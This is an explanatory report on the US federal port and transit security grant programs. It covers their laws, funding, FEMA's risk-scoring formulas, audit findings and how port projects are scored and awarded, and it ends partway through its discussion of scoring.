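# The Port Security and Transit Security Grant Programs: How They Allocate Money and What Is Known of Their Results

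## What the two grant programs are and how they began

The Port Security Grant Program and the Transit Security Grant Program are United States federal programs that pay for hardening, meaning physical, technical or staffing measures that make a site or system harder to attack. The first serves seaports and river ports, and the second serves passenger rail, city buses and ferries. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, administers both, along with two related programs, one for Amtrak and one for intercity buses.

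The federal government pays for this work through grants largely because others run the sites. The country has more than 300 ports, and their ownership varies, according to *Port Security* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. A port authority may be an independent body under state law, a branch of a city or state government, or a joint agency of two states. Freight carriers, terminal operators and railroads do business inside its boundaries. The usual economic case for a subsidy is that a camera on one company's pier may protect the whole harbor, but the company has little reason to pay for the benefit to others.

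### The two laws

Congress authorized the port program in the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which became law that November. The grant provision, now section 70107 of title 46 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to allocate funds "based on risk", chiefly to carry out security plans for port regions and individual facilities.

Many of the later rules follow from that instruction. Because funding depends on risk, FEMA has to rate ports against one another, and a low-risk port with an excellent project may get nothing. Funding also depends on security plans, so an applicant that wants a patrol boat must supply the relevant plan and explain how the boat fits into it. The Captain of the Port, the local Coast Guard commander who oversees port security, must then determine that the project addresses a weakness the Coast Guard has identified. Within those limits, grants can cover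 a broad range of costs, including extra guards whom the Coast Guard requires, fences, lighting, cameras, security vessels, screening equipment, vulnerability assessments, and exercises. Congress restricted the construction of buildings and set a default ceiling of $1 million per project on equipment and infrastructure, which the Secretary may raise within limits.

Port security funding seems to be slightly older than the statute. FEMA dates the program to 2001 in its latest notice of funding opportunity, *Fiscal Year 2026 Port Security Grant Program (PSGP)* (2026). This yearly public document states who may apply, for what, and how reviewers judge applications. GAO counts an appropriation for every year from 2002 through 2025. Since fiscal 2002 began in October 2001, the act of November 2002 probably made an existing program permanent.

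Until October 2009, a clause of the port law required the Secretary to report to Congress each year on progress. The report had to describe how the 2002 act had improved security at one port of the Secretary's choosing. This is about as close as Congress came, in this section of the code, to asking for proof of results.

The Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007 governs the transit grants. According to FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Transit Security Grant Program* (2026), sections 1405 and 1406 require a high-risk transit agency that takes grant money to write a security plan based on a security assessment, and to spend the money on items identified in the assessment or the plan. Port grants follow the same order of assessment, plan and purchase. The transit grants, like the port grants, began before the law was passed, and the department was already allocating transit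 money for fiscal 2006.

### Who runs them

The port statute assigns the grants to "the Secretary" and lets the department decide how to divide the work. In the transit program, that division was unclear for some years. GAO's *Transit Security Grant Program* (2009) found that FEMA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) managed the program together without a document defining their roles. They did not share grant information, so TSA had trouble telling transit agencies the status of their grants.

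FEMA and TSA later signed a memorandum of agreement that made FEMA responsible for administering the program. FEMA handled award acceptance, project extensions, financial reporting, monitoring, the release of funds, and environmental and historic-preservation reviews. TSA was responsible for intelligence, assessing risk and vulnerability, ranking transit assets nationwide, and setting the program's priorities.

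The Coast Guard is FEMA's main partner in the port program and contributes local knowledge. Port authorities, police and fire departments, federal agencies and private companies sit with the Captain of the Port on 43 Area Maritime Security Committees across the country. Each committee maintains an Area Maritime Security Plan for its region, which it is to update every five years. The plan names at least three high-risk scenarios for a "Transportation Security Incident", the legal term for an event that causes significant loss of life, environmental damage, or disruption to transport or the economy. GAO gives as examples an attack on a crowded ferry or cruise ship, a cyberattack on a port facility, and a release of toxic chemicals from a vessel. Reviewers of grant applications measure each project against these scenarios.

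The Captain of the Port takes part in nearly every stage. Some captains ask to see proposed projects before the deadline. The captain checks that an applicant complies with maritime security rules, organizes the first review of applications, and may suggest changes to the resulting ranking. The captain also certifies whether a project has a port-wide benefit, which can halve the share of the cost that a private company must pay. TSA and the Maritime Administration, an agency of the Department of Transportation, join the national review that follows.

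### Who may apply

Any entity subject to an Area Maritime Security Plan may apply for a port grant. These entities include port authorities, facility operators, and state, local and territorial agencies. FEMA defines a facility operator broadly, as anyone who owns, leases or operates a structure of any kind in, on, under or next to waters under United States jurisdiction. Terminal companies, ferry systems, harbor pilots and merchants' exchanges all qualify. For-profit firms can therefore apply directly, without going through a public agency.

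The exclusions are narrower. Security companies that guard ports for hire may not apply, and neither may equipment vendors on behalf of their customers. FEMA also turns away applicants in default on a Coast Guard notice of violation, as well as users of LOGINK, a logistics data platform that the Chinese government provides. An entity may file one application in each port area, with up to five projects in it. (A port area is a group of nearby ports that FEMA treats as one unit when it scores risk. There were 131 of them in 2024.)

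A single harbor can thus have many recipients. In October 2024 the Port of Long Beach won more than $2.6 million, and the department awarded another $4.2 million to the port police, the city fire department and six terminals in the port, as Maritime Professional's *Port of Long Beach Awarded $2.6 Million Federal Security Grant* (2024) reported.

Only public transit agencies that FEMA names in an appendix to its notice can receive transit grants. FEMA draws up the list from ridership figures and from the urban areas that have historically qualified for the Urban Area Security Initiative, a separate homeland security grant for large cities. The appendix gives an amount for each agency, and the agency applies for that amount. If a listed agency does not apply, FEMA divides its share among those that did. A listed agency therefore mostly has to show that it will spend its allocation properly,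 whereas a port applicant competes project by project against other ports.

To receive a transit security grant, an agency must have a current security plan based on an assessment no more than three years old at the time of the award. TSA's inspectors offer one such assessment, the Baseline Assessment for Security Enhancement. The police forces that protect the system must approve the plan, and the agency must take part in a regional working group on transit security. Ferry operators, who could qualify for either program, must choose one each year.

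### A grant year

The cycle starts when Congress passes the Department of Homeland Security's annual appropriation. FEMA then publishes its funding notices, and applicants respond. Reviewers score the port projects and check the transit ones, and the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final decision on the port awards. Recipients have about three years to finish the work.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *FY2026 Port Security Grant Program Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2026) announced that FEMA had released the fiscal 2026 port notice on June 24, 2026, nearly nine months into a federal fiscal year that ends on September 30. Applications closed on July 24. Applicants therefore had thirty days, and FEMA warns that registration in the government's grant systems can take up to four weeks. FEMA planned to select port projects by August 23 and make all awards by September 30. A port or transit agency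 that waits for the notice to start planning is probably too late, so the schedule favors organizations with standing plans and staff who have applied before.

The spending period for both programs runs from September 1, 2026 to August 31, 2029. If an award arrives at the end of September, the recipient has one month less to spend it, and port recipients cannot bill FEMA for security work they did before the award. Recipients have sixty days to accept an award, then file financial reports every quarter and performance reports twice a year. Within 120 days of the end of the period, they submit a closing report describing what the project accomplished.

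Each year's grant lasts three years, so a regular recipient may have several open at once. The Port of New Orleans, for example, received $514,964 in 2022, $947,280 in 2023, and then $1,040,583 for surveillance and emergency equipment, with all upgrades due by August 31, 2027, according to MarineLink's *Port of New Orleans Awarded FEMA Port Security Grant*.

### How much money

FEMA counts about 5,300 port grants since the program began, totaling about $3.47 billion, or roughly $650,000 each. The yearly amounts have shrunk, from an average of about $170 million from 2002 through 2017 to a little under $100 million from fiscal 2018 through 2024, when FEMA awarded $690 million in all. The earlier average comes from subtracting that $690 million and the $90 million that Congress appropriated for 2025 from FEMA's total, which leaves about $2.7 billion for the first sixteen years.

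The peak must have come in that earlier period, most likely between fiscal 2007 and 2013, when Congress authorized up to $400 million a year. The authorization set only a ceiling, and the money came through separate appropriations, so the $400 million is not a measure of spending. None of these figures are adjusted for inflation, so buying power fell more steeply than the dollar amounts.

For transit, GAO reports that the department allocated about $755 million for fiscal 2006 through 2008, or roughly $250 million a year. The fiscal 2026 sum is about a third of that annual average.

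| Fiscal 2026, as FEMA planned it | Port program | Transit program |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $95 million | $88.35 million |
| Number of awards | 200 | 25 |
| Range of a single award | $18,000 to $3.5 million | $431,327 to $33.9 million |
| Eligible applicants | Public agencies and private facility operators | Listed public transit agencies |
| Cost match (the recipient's share) | Yes, with exceptions | None |

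The two programs have similar total funding but distribute it differently. The largest transit award would be 38 percent of the transit program's money, while no port award could exceed 4 percent of the port program's.

Fiscal 2026 port awards have begun to reach recipients. Galveston Wharves' *Port of Galveston Strengthening Security with $1.18M in Federal Grants* lists four, totaling $1,180,524 in federal money. The largest will pay for upkeep of existing security systems, and the others will pay for video surveillance on access roads, smart padlocks and a mobile vehicle barrier.

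### Outputs, outcomes and the auditors

Judging whether such purchases work depends on distinguishing output measures from outcome measures. An output measure counts what a grant paid for, such as cameras bought or exercises held. An outcome measure tracks the change the grant was meant to cause, such as fewer successful intrusions.

One port official told GAO that he had documented a fall in intrusion attempts after his port used grant money to build a physical barrier. The barrier is an output of the grant, while the fall in attempts is weak evidence of an outcome, since attempts at that one port might have dropped anyway. If the port had reported only that it finished the barrier on time and within budget, FEMA would know that the money was spent as intended but not whether intrusions had stopped. FEMA's performance measures for the 2026 port grants are all counts, including the number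 of exercises and training events the grants fund.

The Government Accountability Office and the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General both provide outside checks on the programs, and this report refers to them repeatedly. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress. Members ask it to examine a program, and it reports on whether the agency followed the law and managed the money well. The Inspector General works inside the department but independently of the officials who run the grants. That office audits the department's programs and takes reports of fraud, waste and mismanagement through a public hotline. The port statute requires grant recipients to open their records to both offices.

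GAO cannot force agencies to follow its recommendations, but it tracks whether they do. It made seven recommendations in its 2009 transit audit and has since closed all seven as implemented, one of them based on documents that FEMA supplied in July 2016. That status means the agency took the step GAO asked for, such as signing a memorandum or adopting a new metric, which is closer to an output than to an outcome.

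## How FEMA measures the risk of a port or transit system

Because both grants must follow risk, FEMA needs a number for the danger each place faces. It starts from a formula common in homeland security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

GAO's *Port Security Grant Program* (2011), an audit of the port grants, defines threat as the relative likelihood of an attack, vulnerability as the relative exposure to an attack, and consequence as the relative expected impact of an attack. When the department rates threat, it considers both an adversary's intent and capability.

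In the textbook version of the formula, threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. With a 10 percent chance of attack, a 50 percent chance of success and a loss of $200 million, the expected loss is $10 million. FEMA's scores rank places against one another and cannot be converted into deaths or dollars. FEMA also defines vulnerability more loosely. It can include almost any feature that leaves a place open to attack, which is why the number of ferry passengers counts as a vulnerability.

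Multiplying the three factors widens the differences between scores. If one port rates half as high as another on all three, its score is one-eighth as large. FEMA scales port scores from 1 to 100, and in fiscal 2024, 79 of the 131 port areas scored 1.26 or lower, according to GAO's 2025 audit. FEMA later multiplies the risk score by a rating of each project, so a project in a low-scoring port area needs a much higher rating to match one in a high-scoring area.

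### When every place is equally vulnerable

For several years, one of the three factors, vulnerability, had no effect on how transit regions or ports ranked by risk. GAO found in 2009 that the department gave every transit region the same vulnerability value. The port model had the same flaw until fiscal 2011, and so did the model for the department's grants to states and large cities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model sets vulnerability at 0.5 for two ports, and one of them, Port A, then uses a grant to cut its real vulnerability to 0.3.

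| | Threat | Consequence | Model's score (vulnerability fixed at 0.5) | Real vulnerability after A's grant | Real risk after A's grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port A | 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Port B | 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 0.5 | 15 |

If FEMA had fixed vulnerability at 1 instead, the scores would be 40 and 30. The ratio of Port A's score to the other port's is four to three either way, so FEMA could delete vulnerability from the formula without changing either port's rank or share of the total. The grant makes Port A the safer of the two, but its score stays at 20, so a funder who follows the scores will keep giving it the larger amount.

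The department told GAO that it had no data on how vulnerability differed among transit agencies. The agencies had commissioned security assessments, but these varied in scope and method, and FEMA officials doubted they could compare them consistently. TSA officials said they considered ridership the main known vulnerability, since it indicates how many people an attack would expose and how open a system is. GAO replied that the model already used ridership to measure consequence. Counting it again under vulnerability would add no information about how regions differ, and if the two measures were multiplied, the ridership figure would be squared.

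GAO also objected that a single constant does not show how a region's vulnerability varies by type of attack. A region may be highly vulnerable to one type and well protected against another, depending on the countermeasures it already has.

GAO's 2009 criticism concerned whether the model included the required elements of risk. The auditors did not evaluate the quality of the data, which came mostly from TSA. FEMA managed the model with a contractor, Digital Sandbox. The model produced a risk score for each region, and the department sorted the regions into two tiers. The higher tier held about 80 percent of total risk in fiscal 2007 and about 93 percent in fiscal 2008. Because vulnerability was constant, the increase must have come from the other inputs or from the way the department drew the tiers.

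DHS agreed to add vulnerability to the transit model and said it would do so for the fiscal 2010 grants. The updated model took effect with the 2012 cycle, according to GAO's *Transit Security* (2023). The port model changed earlier, in fiscal 2011. Officials credited that change to three outside reviews: a 2008 GAO audit of the state and city grants, a 2010 National Academies review, and a study by the Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute later in 2010.

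### The port model

In fiscal 2011 the department grouped 145 ports into 90 port areas and scored each one. GAO lists the inputs and their weights.

| Factor | Weight in the total | Inputs, with their weights in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 30% | No breakdown given |
| Vulnerability | 20% | Four inputs at 5% each: ferry riders, cruise passengers, calls by foreign vessels, and hazardous materials weighted by nearby population |
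| Consequence | 50% | Indexes of national infrastructure (20%), the economy (20%), national security (10%) and population (2%) |

The four consequence weights add up to 52 percent, so GAO's text version must contain a misprint in at least one of them.

The vulnerability inputs are simple to compute. The ferry figure is average daily ridership, and the cruise figure is the number of passengers who board in a year. Foreign vessel calls are arrivals of foreign-flagged ships whose last port was abroad. For hazardous materials, the department multiplied the volume passing through the port by the population within five miles.

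Percentages like these are normally used in a weighted sum. In a formula that multiplies the factors, they would not affect the ranking, because multiplying every port's threat score by 0.3 changes all the final scores in the same proportion. The weights therefore matter to the ranking only if FEMA adds the factors or applies the weights in some other way, such as exponents. GAO's diagram of the 2011 model includes the percentages but no equation. A constant vulnerability score would not affect the ranking in a sum either, because it would add the same amount to every port. Designers of similar scores should publish the equation along with the weights.

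The new inputs let vulnerability scores differ between ports, but GAO found that they did not account for security improvements. If a port installed cameras throughout its ferry system, an attack on the ferries should become harder, but the port's vulnerability score would not change because the model counts only passengers. GAO concluded that the model would probably keep ranking the same ports as the riskiest even if they improved their security. The scores would also not reflect the benefits of the grants.

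Some improvements could affect a port's score through the Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model, a Coast Guard tool that rates individual targets such as a ferry terminal or a chemical plant. Local port partners estimate vulnerability and consequence, and Coast Guard intelligence estimates the threat. FEMA included the results in its consequence factor as the percentage of the nation's high-risk assets located in each port. A terminal that improved its security might eventually no longer be counted as high-risk. However, the tool handles one asset at a time and cannot assess a project that protects many assets at once, such as a shared radio system. FEMA had been steering port grants toward such projects since 2007.

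GAO also thought one of the inputs, a count of foreign ships, was needlessly crude. The Coast Guard already classified arriving ships by security risk to decide which to board, and an official in that program said its data would indicate danger better than the count. FEMA had considered using the data but chose the count because it was short of time.

GAO's 2011 audit therefore recommended that FEMA develop a vulnerability index that accounts for security improvements, and that it use the most precise data available until the index was ready. DHS agreed with both recommendations. It called the new index a key goal that it revisited every year, but gave GAO no details of how it would develop it.

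Little seems to have come of this, judging by the description of the port model in GAO's 2025 audit. FEMA still uses the number of foreign-flagged vessels that enter a port and the surrounding population's exposure to hazardous materials. A newer input, soft target risk, takes its data from the Coast Guard's tool, but it is a count of maritime assets where crowds may be open to attack. Adding cameras or guards would not obviously change any of these numbers.

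FEMA has also added a floor. Its guidance holds that all port areas have some basic vulnerability, so the model gives each of them a baseline of 40 percent. If the inputs move a port only within the remaining 60 percent, as the word "baseline" implies, the vulnerability factor is

vulnerability = 0.4 + 0.6 × v

where v runs from 0 for the least exposed port to 1 for the most exposed. The most vulnerable port in the country can then rate at most two and a half times as high as the least vulnerable. If threat times consequence is three times as large at one port as at another, no difference in vulnerability can reverse their order. The baseline is defensible, since no working harbor is invulnerable, but it brings back part of the old constant.

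Two arguments support leaving security improvements out of the score. FEMA officials said that collecting and validating data on every improvement at every port would be difficult. Counting improvements would also penalize ports that spent their grants well, because they would look safer the next year and receive less, while ports that wasted the money would keep their ranking. A funder could avoid this by using one score to divide the money and another to track progress. FEMA now offers ports a voluntary tool for tracking progress, the Port Risk Assessment Methodology.

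Port areas with higher risk scores generally received more money. GAO calculated the correlation between a port area's risk score and its allocation at 0.93 for fiscal 2010 and 0.97 for fiscal 2011, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures are good evidence that officials did not steer money to favored ports, but they don't show whether the scores were accurate.

The scores also changed considerably from year to year. The highest-risk group of ports accounted for 43.5 percent of total risk in fiscal 2010 and 54.4 percent in fiscal 2011, the year the vulnerability factor changed. Without limits on how fast an allocation could fall, three of the seven port areas in that group would have lost more than a quarter of their money in 2011, and eight in the next group would have lost more than half. Revisions to the model and its data probably account for much of the change, since real danger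 is unlikely to have shifted that much in twelve months.

### The transit model

By fiscal 2021 the transit model was more detailed than the 2011 port model. FEMA scored an agency's rail and bus systems separately, using the same factor weights for each, and used the result to rate the agency from 1 to 10 relative to other applicants.

| Factor | Weight | Inputs, with their share of the factor |
|---|---|---|
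| Threat | 25% | Physical terrorist threat to the urban area, 100% |
| Vulnerability | 25% | Assessed Vulnerability Index 20%, Soft Target Index 20%, Transit Infrastructure Index 60% |
| Consequence | 50% | Population Index 75%, National Infrastructure Index 25% |

The threat data come from the department's intelligence office, which assigns each metropolitan area to one of four threat levels, so every transit agency in the same area gets the same rating. The Soft Target Index reflects special events such as the Super Bowl. The Transit Infrastructure Index depends on whether an agency serves a station, bridge or other asset that TSA considers nationally critical. For rail, it also depends on the agency's miles of underground track. The Population Index is the average number of weekday boardings.

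The Assessed Vulnerability Index addresses GAO's 2009 complaint. TSA gives FEMA an agency's results on five of the seventeen items in its Baseline Assessment for Security Enhancement: security plans, employee training, public awareness, drills, and whether the agency has an established risk assessment. FEMA inverts and averages these results, so that better security produces a lower vulnerability rating. An agency can improve its rating by training its staff, but probably not by adding a fence or camera system, even though equipment received $211.5 million of the program's funding from fiscal 2015 through 2021, second only to law enforcement.

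The index also makes up only 5 percent of an agency's score, if the weights add up in the ordinary way, compared with 37.5 percent for weekday boardings. Hardening might affect the National Infrastructure Index, which FEMA classifies as a measure of consequence, because TSA considers the current vulnerability of critical stations and bridges when it supplies data for that index.

The review is voluntary, and FEMA gives agencies that skip it the average score. In GAO's example, the average is 68 percent, so FEMA would assign a vulnerability of 32 to every agency without a review. An agency that would have scored 90 percent, for a vulnerability of 10, therefore looks riskier if it skips the review, while one that would have scored below average looks safer. The distortion is minor because the index makes up only 5 percent of the total, but a funder that gave such an index more weight would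 have to make the review compulsory.

The way FEMA combines the two modes of transport has a much larger effect. Rail counts for 95 percent of the score and buses for 5 percent, and an agency with no trains receives a zero for rail. As a result, almost any rail agency outranks even the bus-only agency at greatest risk. Before any rescaling, a bus-only agency with the highest possible risk rating of 10 has a combined score of 0.5, while a rail-only agency with a rating of 1 has a score of 0.95.

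FEMA officials could not tell GAO why the weights were set at 95 and 5. They said that rail is generally more vulnerable and that an attack on it would do more harm, which supports a higher weight for rail but does not explain the specific number. The weights were chosen at the start of the program, and no one recorded the reasons. FEMA also had no written reasons for the weights within the vulnerability and consequence factors. In fiscal 2020 it moved the National Infrastructure Index from vulnerability to consequence and reported the change to Congress without justifying it. Officials said that such decisions came from informal conversations with experts.

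Without a record of why rail counts for 95 percent, nobody can tell when the reason no longer applies, for instance after terrorists change how they attack. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, had advised the department in 2010 to document its risk analyses. GAO made a similar recommendation in 2018 about the grants to states and large cities. FEMA carried it out for those programs but by 2023 had not done the same for transit.

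GAO also found in 2023 that the model covered only physical attacks. The department had named cybersecurity a national priority for the transit grants in fiscal 2019, and officials at 15 of the 23 agencies that GAO interviewed listed cyberattacks among their top threats. FEMA already used cyber threat data for the state and city grants. It considered adding them to the transit model but decided against it because the data described whole urban areas rather than individual transit agencies. GAO pointed out that the physical threat data in the model have the same limitation.

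GAO is right that FEMA was inconsistent, but FEMA's concern has some merit. A city's cyber figure combines threats to all its critical industries, weighted by how many people work in each. A city with many banks and hospitals could score high for reasons that have little to do with its subway. A target's location also matters less in a cyberattack than in a bombing. Adding the urban data would therefore have included cyber risk in the score, but might have assigned it to the wrong places.

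DHS agreed with both recommendations. FEMA officials said they were looking for a better source of cyber data and considering internal rules for changing the weights, but GAO's report describes no change to the model.

In January 2021, FEMA released a more detailed method, the Public Transit Risk Assessment Methodology, in which a panel of experts inside a transit agency rates the risk to each of the agency's assets. Officials planned to require the results with applications starting in fiscal 2024. Because each panel rates its own system, comparing agencies may present the same difficulty that FEMA raised in 2009.

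### Attackers who choose their targets

GAO's criticisms all concern the formula's inputs, but some risk analysts object to the formula itself. Multiplying three separately estimated numbers makes sense for hazards such as earthquakes, whose likelihood does not depend on how weak the buildings are. But terrorists can study their targets, so the threat to a place depends partly on how vulnerable it is and how much damage an attack would do there.

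Louis Anthony Cox made this case in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (*Risk Analysis*, 2008). One of his points is that multiplying average threat by average vulnerability understates the expected loss when the two rise and fall together. Suppose a site's vulnerability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and analysts don't know which. Attackers can tell, and they strike with probability 0.2 if the site is strong and 0.8 if it is weak. Both factors average 0.5, so for a loss of 100 the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. The true expected loss is the average of 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 and 0.8 × 0.8 × 100, which is 34.

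The point matters more once someone spends money on hardening. Take two ports, again with invented numbers. Port A has a threat of 0.8, a vulnerability of 0.5 and a consequence of 100, for a risk of 40. Port B has a threat of 0.2, the same vulnerability and a consequence of 80, for a risk of 8. Suppose a grant halves Port A's vulnerability. If threat stays the same, Port A's risk falls to 20 and the total falls from 48 to 28. But Port B is now the more rewarding target. If attackers shift towards it, so that the threat is 0.2 at A and 0.8 at B, the risks become 5 and 32. The total is then 37, so the grant has reduced risk by 11 points rather than 20.

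Cox also argued that a ranking by risk is a poor guide to spending. Another million dollars may do little to reduce risk at the riskiest port, while a cheap fix elsewhere would prevent more harm. The formula has no term for cost or for how much a project would reduce risk. FEMA's later scoring of projects partly addresses this objection.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound framework for thinking about risk. It rejected simply multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk, on the ground that the three factors are not independent. It was one of the reviews that led FEMA to let vulnerability vary between ports, but as of the 2025 audit, FEMA still multiplied the factors.

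Defenders of the formula can reasonably answer that threat ratings already include what intelligence agencies know of attackers' intentions, so if hardening one port drives attackers toward another, later ratings could reflect the shift. But a scale with four levels for whole metropolitan areas is probably too coarse to show it. A stronger answer is that FEMA needs only a rough order of priority. New York is likely to rank near the top under any sensible method, and in 2008 GAO judged the department's approach to the state and city grants "reasonable," though it criticized how the approach treated vulnerability. The rough order is least reliable in the middle of the list, where small differences in score can decide who gets money.

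Cox instead favored a two-stage model, in which the funder works out how attackers would respond to each possible way of spending the money, then picks the one that leaves them with the least damaging options. This deals with displacement directly, but it requires estimates of what attackers value, what they know about each target and how readily they switch targets. The department had set vulnerability to a constant because it could not compare transit agencies' protections, which are far easier to observe than attackers' preferences.

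## How applications are scored and awards decided

Grants pay for projects, so FEMA needs a score for each project as well as a risk score for the place, and a rule for combining the two. Since 2005, auditors have criticized both the project scores and how officials use them.

### The first rounds of port grants

Between June 2002 and December 2003, the port program awarded about $440 million to 978 projects in three rounds. The Transportation Security Administration led the program at the time, and the department had not yet ranked ports by risk. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2005) found that officials had set out to spend all the available money and spread it over as many applicants as possible. They funded projects despite "dubious scores" on key criteria, leaving the merits of several hundred projects in question. Headquarters and field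 reviewers often disagreed about which projects were eligible or worthwhile and did not consistently record their reasons.

According to the review figures in ENR's trade-press article *Failing Grade for Port Security Funding Program*, a national review board rated 32 percent of the 811 projects in the second and third rounds "below average or worse". In the third round, officials capped each recipient's award so that more applicants could receive money. TSA officials told the auditors that the cap had shifted the program from large projects toward many small ones.

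In 2003 another office in the department ran a parallel fund for port projects, using $75 million from its program for large cities. It chose 14 port areas by risk and fixed the amount for each before it had any applications. It then needed projects to spend the money on, so it turned to unfunded applications from the second round. It paid for 86 projects, although the national board had already decided that 82 of them did not merit funding.

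Press criticism focused on where the grants went. A Los Angeles Times (2005) editorial mocked grants to St. Croix, Martha's Vineyard and six places in landlocked Arkansas. Including Arkansas was a little unfair, since the state has river ports and the program covers them. Asa Hutchinson, then an under secretary at the department, replied that if it had funded only strategic ports, an inspector general would have faulted it for leaving the others exposed. That is a fair argument for including small ports, particularly if attackers look for weak targets, but it doesn't explain why the program funded projects that its own reviewers had rated poorly.

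### The fifth round

The department redesigned the program for the fifth round, in fiscal 2005. It applied a risk formula to 129 ports, declared 66 eligible and sorted those into four tiers, each with its own funding. Projects competed only within their tier. Applicants proposed 543 projects, and the department funded 132 of them for $142 million, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow Up Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2006).

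| Tier | Ports | Money allocated | Average project score | Score of the last project funded in rank order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (highest risk) | 2 | $41.9 million | 64.09 | 56.63 |
| II | 3 | $20.7 million | 96.25 | 91.55 |
| III | 20 | $62.3 million | 103.59 | 93.63 |
| IV | 41 | $17.0 million | 102.46 | 100.02 |

Field reviewers scored each project out of 35. Up to 20 points were for reducing the year's national priority threats, which were bombs carried by small boats, placed underwater or hidden in vehicles on ferries. The other 15 points were split equally between consistency with the Area Maritime Security Plan, local priorities, and risk reduction for the cost. A contractor's software then reweighted the four criteria:

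preliminary score = 2 × national threat + 4 × security plan + 4 × local priorities + 4 × cost-effectiveness

The maximum field score is 100 points, with 40 for the national threat component and 20 for each of the other three. The reweighting cut the national threat component's share of the score from 57 percent to 40 percent. A project that did nothing about the named threats could therefore still earn 60 points, before adjustments for its rank within its port and for the port's risk.

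Twenty of the winners had scored zero on the national threat. They received $29.3 million, more than a fifth of the money, and nearly all were in the top two tiers. Program officials answered that a project could deserve a grant on its other merits. This is plausible for one of the auditors' examples, a set of crash-proof gates that scored well on local priorities. It is less plausible for a $65,000 upgrade to an access-control system, which scored 8 out of 35. The field team said the upgrade would be of limited help with local priorities too.

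The department had also decided to pay only for whole projects. When the next project on the list cost more than the money left in its tier, officials moved down until they reached one they could fully fund. The last project funded in Tier II ranked 38th in its tier and 374th overall. In Tier IV, the 18th-ranked project was not funded because its applicant requested $7.9 million, nearly half the tier's money, while the 50th-ranked project was. One applicant received $3,110 for portable generators to power a lighting system that the department had declined to fund.

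Scores also varied with the reviewers. Projects in the Houston area scored between 9 and 30, while those in New York and New Jersey, in the same risk tier, scored between 3 and 17. The auditors did not compare individual projects, so Houston may have had better proposals, but the field teams' written comments did not explain the gap.

The DHS Office of Inspector General judged the fifth round a marked improvement but still recommended a minimum score, with leftover money going to a lower tier. A year earlier, it had asked the department to consider such a threshold. The department said it was still considering the idea but argued that a weaker project at a riskier port might reduce more risk than a stronger one elsewhere. The auditors replied that the formula already took port risk into account. The department's argument holds only if the weaker project does some good, and a minimum score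 would remove the projects that do almost none.

### The port procedure in fiscal 2024

FEMA later dropped the tiers and now ranks all projects on one list. The public notice did not fully describe the fiscal 2024 procedure, so GAO worked it out from scoring rubrics, training materials and interviews.

FEMA first screens out ineligible applicants. A field review team led by the Coast Guard then decides whether each project is feasible and eligible, and scores how well it serves national goals and local needs. Some teams are committees of port stakeholders, while in other places a single Coast Guard specialist does most of the scoring.

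The national part of the score covers six goals. Two were the department's national priority areas for that year: cybersecurity, and the protection of soft targets and crowded places. The other four, which FEMA calls enduring needs, are planning, training, equipment and exercises. The local part covers the three high-risk scenarios in the Area Maritime Security Plan. Reviewers rate the project from 0 to 9 on each item, weight the items by importance, and combine the two parts:

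field review score = 0.6 × national goals + 0.4 × local vulnerabilities

A project with a port-wide benefit gets 10 percent added to its score. The Coast Guard ranks the projects in each port area, and the Captain of the Port may suggest changes to the order. The list then goes to a national panel led by FEMA, which tells the panelists to accept the field team's recommendations unless a project is ineligible. The panel affects the score mainly by adding 20 percent for projects that address a national priority area. The result is the effectiveness score, which runs from 0 to 100. FEMA multiplies it by the port area's risk score and ranks every project in the country by the product.

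A hypothetical project scores 50 on national goals and 70 on local vulnerabilities, earns the priority bonus, and is in a port area with a risk score of 1.26. For comparison, a second project scores only 7 and is in a port area with an illustrative risk score of 20.

| | Stronger project, low-risk port | Weaker project, high-risk port |
|---|---|---|
| Field review score | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 | 7 |
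| With 20 percent priority bonus | 58 × 1.2 = 69.6 | No bonus |
| Port area's risk score | 1.26 | 20 |
| Final project score | 69.6 × 1.26 = 87.7 | 7 × 20 = 140 |

The weaker project outscores the stronger one by a wide margin. The port-wide bonus would raise the stronger project's score only to 96.5, and even a perfect effectiveness score of 100 would raise it only to 126.

FEMA funds projects in ranked order but caps the total for each of the highest-risk port areas. Once a port area reaches its cap, FEMA passes over the remaining projects there and funds the next-best project elsewhere. In 2024 the cap was $16.5 million for New York-New Jersey, $8.6 million each for Los Angeles-Long Beach and Houston-Galveston, and between $2.6 million and $4.1 million each for Puget Sound, Delaware Bay and the Sabine-Neches River. Together, these caps total about $44 million, or 49 percent of the year's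 $90 million. FEMA officials told GAO that they may try several sets of caps and choose the one that best matches the program's goals.

Since fiscal 2021 FEMA has also set aside 5 percent of the money, $4.5 million in 2024, for highly effective projects in lower-risk port areas, which the Coast Guard had complained rarely won awards. The Coast Guard recommends projects for this money, aiming to spread it widely and to choose those with the most impact. It counted 45 port areas with awards in 2020 and 73 in 2021. Other changes may have contributed to the increase, but GAO also found that the set-aside led to awards in port areas that could not have won on score.

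The Secretary makes the final decisions but, according to FEMA officials, generally accepts the recommendations. In 2024, 326 projects received funding, and another 297 that reviewers had considered qualified did not.

### How risk outweighs project quality

There is a sensible reason to multiply the scores. If the effectiveness score measured the share of a port's risk that a project would remove, then risk times effectiveness would be the amount of risk removed, which a funder wants to maximize. FEMA officials told GAO that they chose multiplication before 2009 and vetted it with Congress.

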